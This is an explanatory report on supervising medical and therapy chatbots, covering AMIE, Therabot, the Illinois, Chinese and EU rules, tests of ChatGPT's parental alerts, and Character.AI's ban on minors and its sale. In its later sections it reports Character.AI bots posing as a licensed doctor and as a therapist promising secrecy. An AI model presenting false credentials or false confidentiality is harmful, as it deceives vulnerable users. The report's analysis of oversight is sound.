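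In 2025 a different version of AMIE talked to 100 patients at a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) returned to live monitoring because they let AMIE suggest possible diagnoses directly to patients. A doctor watched each chat over a video call, with the camera and microphone off, and was to interrupt if the patient was in danger, was very distressed or wanted to stop, or if the chat might cause clinical harm.

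No doctor had to stop a chat. On three occasions a doctor spoke to the patient, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Independent doctors rated its treatment plans, which patients never saw, about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

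Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were relatively low-risk because the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two people with excluded problems still reached the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for their appointment. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing AMIE's limits.

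The clinic's own staff were meant to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had the chance. In g-AMIE's design, a patient waits longer for advice if the case goes unread. In Boston, the patient already had AMIE's suggestions, so those suggestions received one fewer check when staff did not read the transcript.

### Delay, workload and missed failures

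| Arrangement | When a clinician can act | Clinician's work | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | After the reply, within minutes in a detected crisis | Reading all replies and contacting some users | The first bad reply, and errors nobody notices |
| AMIE in Boston | During the chat | Watching the whole chat | A bad reply the patient reads before the doctor interrupts |
| g-AMIE | After the interview but before any advice | About 60% of a text consultation | Questions g-AMIE never asked, and advice that slips past the guardrail |

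Delayed approval is the safest of these arrangements against a single piece of terrible advice, but the worst in an emergency. A patient with a blood clot needs to be told to go to hospital at once, but that is individual advice, so it would have to wait for approval. An operator could make an exception for emergencies, but the chatbot would then have to recognise them without help. Overseeing doctors often added more urgent care to the notes they reviewed, including those by human clinicians, so urgency is evidently hard to recognise.

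A doctor who reads a finished interview also has no answers to questions the interviewer didn't ask. Each case had ten warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them. This was more than either human group covered, and a good clinician would not ask about all ten, but the doctor could still miss the right diagnosis because of a missing answer. Someone watching live could ask the patient immediately, as one of the Boston supervisors did.

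Delayed approval would suit therapy poorly because nearly every reply in therapy is part of the treatment, whereas an interview about a cough leads to one decision at the end. If a clinician had to approve everything personal before Therabot sent it, Therabot could not help someone through a panic attack at 3 a.m.

### Could this serve millions of people?

Therabot's users spent an average of 6.2 hours with it, about as long as eight therapy sessions. A clinician who watched every minute would save no time compared with giving the therapy. Reading the conversations would be faster, taking about 2.2 hours per user if each message and its reply took 30 seconds to check. Responding only to alerts would take the least time. The trial had 15 safety interventions for 101 users, so if each took half an hour, the average would be four and a half minutes per user.

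| Supervision | Clinician's time per user | Users per clinician working 160 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Watching every chat live | 6.2 hours | 26 |
| Reading every exchange | 2.2 hours | 74 |
| Responding to real alerts only | 4.5 minutes | About 2,150 |

Jacobson says that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. With full supervision, a provider could cover only a small fraction of them. Reviewing only alerts might let a provider cover them all, but if three out of four alerts were false and took as long to review as real ones, a clinician could cover only about 540 users. An alarm designed to detect users in crisis would also miss many of the chatbot's own mistakes, such as the medical advice that Therabot's reviewers corrected.

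The same problem limits g-AMIE. A 40% saving would help a busy clinic but do little for a region with hardly any doctors. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision "resource intensive" and hope further supervised studies will show which cases an AI system can safely handle with less supervision. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (2026), Schaekermann and Chen announced one such study, in which Google and the healthcare company Included Health would compare AI with standard care.

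### The cost of withholding a chatbot

Supporters of wider access argue that a chatbot should be compared with the care people actually get, which is often none. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. Valley News (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of American psychologists had no openings for new patients and more than a third accepted no health insurance. If an imperfect chatbot would help most of the people they turn away, requiring a clinician for every conversation harms those people, even though nobody will report that harm as an incident. The same objection applies to bans on AI therapy.

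The numbers make this argument stronger than it may first appear. Let b be the average benefit per user and h the average harm. Unsupervised use does more good overall if:

users without supervision × (b − h without supervision) > users with supervision × (b − h with supervision)

If one clinician could read the chats of only 74 of the 1,600 people who need help, giving all 1,600 an unsupervised chatbot would do more good than giving 74 a supervised one, even if each person gained only a twentieth as much. This is true only if the unsupervised chatbot does more good than harm on average, which the Therabot trial did not measure. Even then, a few people could die while many feel somewhat better.

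Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who has no role in the project, doubts that constant availability is a benefit. He doesn't answer ordinary questions around the clock because he thinks patients could become dependent on him. He also notes that an app receives only what a patient types and has no legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Heinz acknowledges the risk of attachment and says that some users were disappointed when the trial ended. Both men's concerns are greatest for people with no clinician, since there may be nobody to notice if the chatbot makes them worse.

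MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly half of people with a self-reported mental disorder had turned to a chatbot. Keeping Therabot off the market may therefore leave them using ChatGPT or an untested app. This is a good reason to make a tested chatbot available, but not to trust the others. MedPath quotes Jacobson as saying that the trial did "quite the opposite" of validating commercial products, most of which probably have no trained staff monitoring conversations. At least two unrelated products are also called Therabot, so the name alone doesn't identify the chatbot that was tested.

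In August 2026 Dartmouth's version was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz could not say whether or when it would be released to the public. A further trial could randomly assign users to full review or to alerts alone, and measure what the extra reading prevents. Such a trial would need many thousands of participants to detect differences in the rarest and worst outcomes.

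## Laws that require a person in charge: Illinois, China and the European Union

Therabot's staff read its replies after users received them. Illinois bans companies from selling such a service to the public as therapy, even if their staff review the replies carefully. Miller (2025) reported in *It's a law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the ban on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately.

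### What Illinois allows and forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, to offer the public any service meant to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The Act does not count physicians as licensed professionals, so its limits on the use of AI do not clearly apply to psychiatrists.

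| Task | May a licensed professional use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Yes |
| Messages about logistics, without therapeutic advice | Yes |
| Therapy notes and other records | Yes, but the client must first consent in writing if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session |
| Finding trends in anonymised data | Yes, if the professional reviews the analysis |
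| Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Only if the professional reviews and approves them |
| Therapeutic conversation with clients | No |
| Independent therapeutic decisions | No |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |

The professional is fully responsible for everything the AI produces. A client's consent must be specific and revocable, and accepting a general terms-of-use agreement does not count.

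Illinois requires a professional to review and approve AI treatment plans before they are sent, although a press release from the Illinois House Democrats (2025) described the bill as ruling out such plans altogether. The enacted law does not define "review", set a minimum time for it or require the professional to record any changes. A therapy chatbot would be illegal even with live monitoring, because the AI may not hold the conversation at all.

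The ban on detecting mental states arguably covers programs that look for signs of suicidal intent, like the one that alerted Therabot's staff. A therapist who used such a program to watch for a crisis between appointments would be taking a legal risk.

### Chatbots and apps outside the Act

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help or educational materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot can't use the peer support exemption, which covers only people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

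The exemptions do not mention general chatbots or wellness apps, so their status depends on the Act's definitions. A meditation app probably counts as self-help material. ChatGPT appears to fall outside the Act as long as OpenAI does not offer it as therapy, even if a depressed user has much the same conversation with it as with a banned app. The Act treats reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication only in "a clinical or professional setting".

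The Act also covers services meant to "improve" mental health, so an app that advertises relief from anxiety might count as therapy despite a disclaimer.

### Penalties and enforcement

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act has no provision allowing patients to sue.

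The Illinois law also does not define a single violation. If an illegal therapy app had 500 users in Illinois who each sent 260 messages, the average in the Therabot trial, it could have committed one violation, 500 (one per user) or 130,000 (one per message).

| What counts as one violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Offering the app | $10,000 |
| Each user | $5 million |
| Each message | $1.3 billion |

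If those users each paid $20 a month, the app would earn $120,000 a year in Illinois. A company could treat the smallest penalty as a business expense, but either of the larger ones would probably ruin it.

It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under the Act. Other states have different rules. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bans companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah's House Bill 452 permits mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. Many more proposals have followed, and Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety.

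States can also use older laws to act against bots that pose as professionals. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a May 2026 action in which Pennsylvania's medical board alleged that a character on Character.AI had presented itself as a licensed doctor. Such a case is fairly easy to prove because the bot's messages are the evidence.

### Arguments over the Illinois law

Barbara Hernandez, a state representative who backed the bill, compared AI therapy to having stomach pain treated by someone who pretends to have medical training. A licensed therapist has passed exams, owes duties to the client and can lose their licence. The comparison is strongest when a bot claims to be a therapist (the Impostor effect) and weaker when users know they are talking to a machine and have no therapist to turn to.

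The main objection is that the law applies whether or not a chatbot works. It bans a therapy bot that has done well in a randomised trial, but probably not an untested companion chatbot whose maker avoids the word "therapy". Developers therefore have a reason to describe their products vaguely and less reason to run trials. Supporters can reply that nobody has yet shown that a generative chatbot can safely act as a therapist without supervision. That justifies caution now, but the Act has no procedure for approving a product if better evidence emerges.

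Officials could easily check compliance with parts of the law, because advertisements are public and an investigator can download an app and pose as a client. A therapist's own use of AI is much harder to check, because therapy records are confidential and an approved plan looks the same whether or not anyone read it properly. Even edits are weak evidence of a proper reading, as the Baltimore-Washington simulation showed. The department could compare when the software produced a plan with when the therapist approved it, or ask professionals to review test plans with known errors, but the Act requires neither.

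### China's plan for a human takeover

China's regulators proposed letting chatbots offer emotional support but having a person step in during an emergency. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft rules on 27 December 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft covered public services in mainland China that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating, but not companies' internal tools or products for users abroad. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, call it a significant expansion of China's AI rules, which had focused on controlling online content.

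The draft required the company to have a person take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm. This is a form of live monitoring in which a program can alert a person. The requirement would do more than OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which does not put a person into the chat.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* notes that five government bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the measures ban verbal abuse, content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and content that makes users emotionally dependent in ways that could distort their real relationships. A company could in principle meet those bans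 with better training and filters, without human involvement. It is unconfirmed whether the final measures kept the draft's takeover duty, so that duty may not be current Chinese law.

A person can do things in a crisis that a chatbot usually can't, such as phone a relative and find out whether the user is alone. But the duty would require a lot of staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with ten million weekly users would need 15,000 takeovers a week. If each took half an hour, they would occupy about 190 people working 40 hours a week, and more in practice because some would have to work at night.

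A takeover could also do harm. Someone who has confided in a machine may stop talking when a stranger appears, and calling a guardian could endanger a user whose family is the problem. Users who know the rule may avoid the words that trigger it. The word "explicitly" limits false alarms but leaves out people who only hint at their plans.

### Testing emergency rules from outside

Outsiders can test a duty to intervene by posing as users in distress, as two groups did with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers set up four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in different countries, linked each to a parent's account, and used each to ask the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and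 drugs.

The parent accounts in Britain and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Those in the United States and Canada received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent account received a warning about eating disorders.

Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%, so the test shows that alerts can fail but not how often they do. If a regulator ran independent tests on 59 accounts and all of them led to an intervention, it could be 95% confident that the true intervention rate was above 95%.

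The age of an account can also affect test results. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without setting off an alert. Brinsa adds that the institute's testers got alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A regulator that used only new accounts could underestimate how well a system protects long-term users. Where people respond to the alerts, each fake crisis also takes up time that a real user may need.

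### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the design of certain systems so that people can supervise them. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
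- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules address the danger Gaube and colleagues described, that an overseer may lack the understanding or power to do the job.

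Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it helps to keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams or assessing whether someone should get credit.

Most general chatbots are not classified as high-risk because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and open-ended conversation is not a listed purpose. The EU's oversight duty would therefore not have applied to Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. An employer that adapted a chatbot to rank applicants, which is a listed purpose, could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical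 device, and could be high-risk for that reason. As in Illinois, two chatbots that produce the same text may face different rules because their makers describe them differently.

Even for chatbots that Article 14 doesn't cover, the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But neither rule requires that a person be able to stop a bad reply.

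Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems with a listed purpose now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The European Commission had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards were not ready. That is a fair argument for delaying design rules, since a company that builds its product before the standards arrive may have to rebuild it. But organisations already use AI to sort job applications and assess borrowers, and the people affected will wait longer for Article 14's protection.

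Article 14's best feature is that it makes the designer partly responsible for good supervision. An overseer can't do much if the system's weak points are hidden or there is no way to stop it. However, although the article requires that people be able to catch errors, it sets no minimum for how many they must catch. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works would apply here too.

The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. For most of the listed purposes, providers assess their own compliance, but they must keep documentation and logs that the authorities can demand. If the logs record each override, they can also be used to check how well the overseers catch errors. For example, overseers might reverse only 1% of a system's recommendations because the system is excellent or because nobody is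 paying attention. If independent experts recheck a sample and find that 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the overseers caught at most a fifth of the errors.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 to try to protect children, without waiting for a law to require it. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access on 25 November. At the time, the company was facing lawsuits from families, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after forming a close attachment to one of its characters. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several of the cases.

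To find users who lie about their age, the company used software that estimates age from a person's conversations and other data. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that adults the software mistakes for minors can prove their age to an outside service with an identity document.

Minors got a feature called Stories in place of open-ended chat. They pick two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices in a branching plot, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This resembles the menus of approved replies described at the start, but it restricts the user more than the model. A child can no longer tell a character about a private crisis over hundreds of messages, but AI still creates the stories, which can go wrong. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, alleges that Stories let minors see explicit relationships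 and violence. The company says it limits sexual and violent content.

Kentucky also alleges that children could still get into open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. Bot Mutiny reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told a court in October that users could get around the ban. These accusations come from the company's legal opponents, and the number of minors who get through is unknown. An outsider could estimate it by opening accounts with adult birthdates, writing like a 13-year-old and recording how long the software takes to react.

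Even good age estimation makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 200,000 of a million users are minors, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Then 20,000 minors keep their access, and 40,000 adults have to show identification or lose theirs. A stricter setting would detect more minors but also wrongly flag more adults.

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans for chatbots. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying measures that did not work for social media, and that bans would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls can also fail, as the ChatGPT alerts did. Unlike most forms of supervision, a ban does not require anyone to read children's conversations or recognise when one becomes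 dangerous, an advantage that matters most when harm builds up slowly.

### The bankruptcy and the future of the ban

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed the filing on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The service kept running while the company looked for a buyer.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company attributed to high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, adds that legal costs contributed, but that the company said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Minors were probably important to the business, but only about 2.1 million of the 21.6 million American accounts created by March 2025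 had a declared age under 18. The ban on minors therefore should not be blamed for ruining the company.

On 2 December, the company announced the winners of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, bid over $32 million for the platform, including its models and users' chat histories. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies the firm's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million.

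The sale shows that any rule leading companies to keep conversations for review creates a risk that those conversations will later be sold. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recalls that a character posing as a therapist promised a tester that everything they shared would stay between the two of them. The company says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer, but it must know which users are minors to exclude them. The states believe that the company misclassified many minors as adults, so their chats could be transferred with the rest. Jones adds that deleting a child's chats would not necessarily remove their traces from a model trained on them.

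The states warned that the ban on open-ended chat for minors is voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. They want any buyer to restrict such chats, check ages using more than a declared birthdate, and remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.
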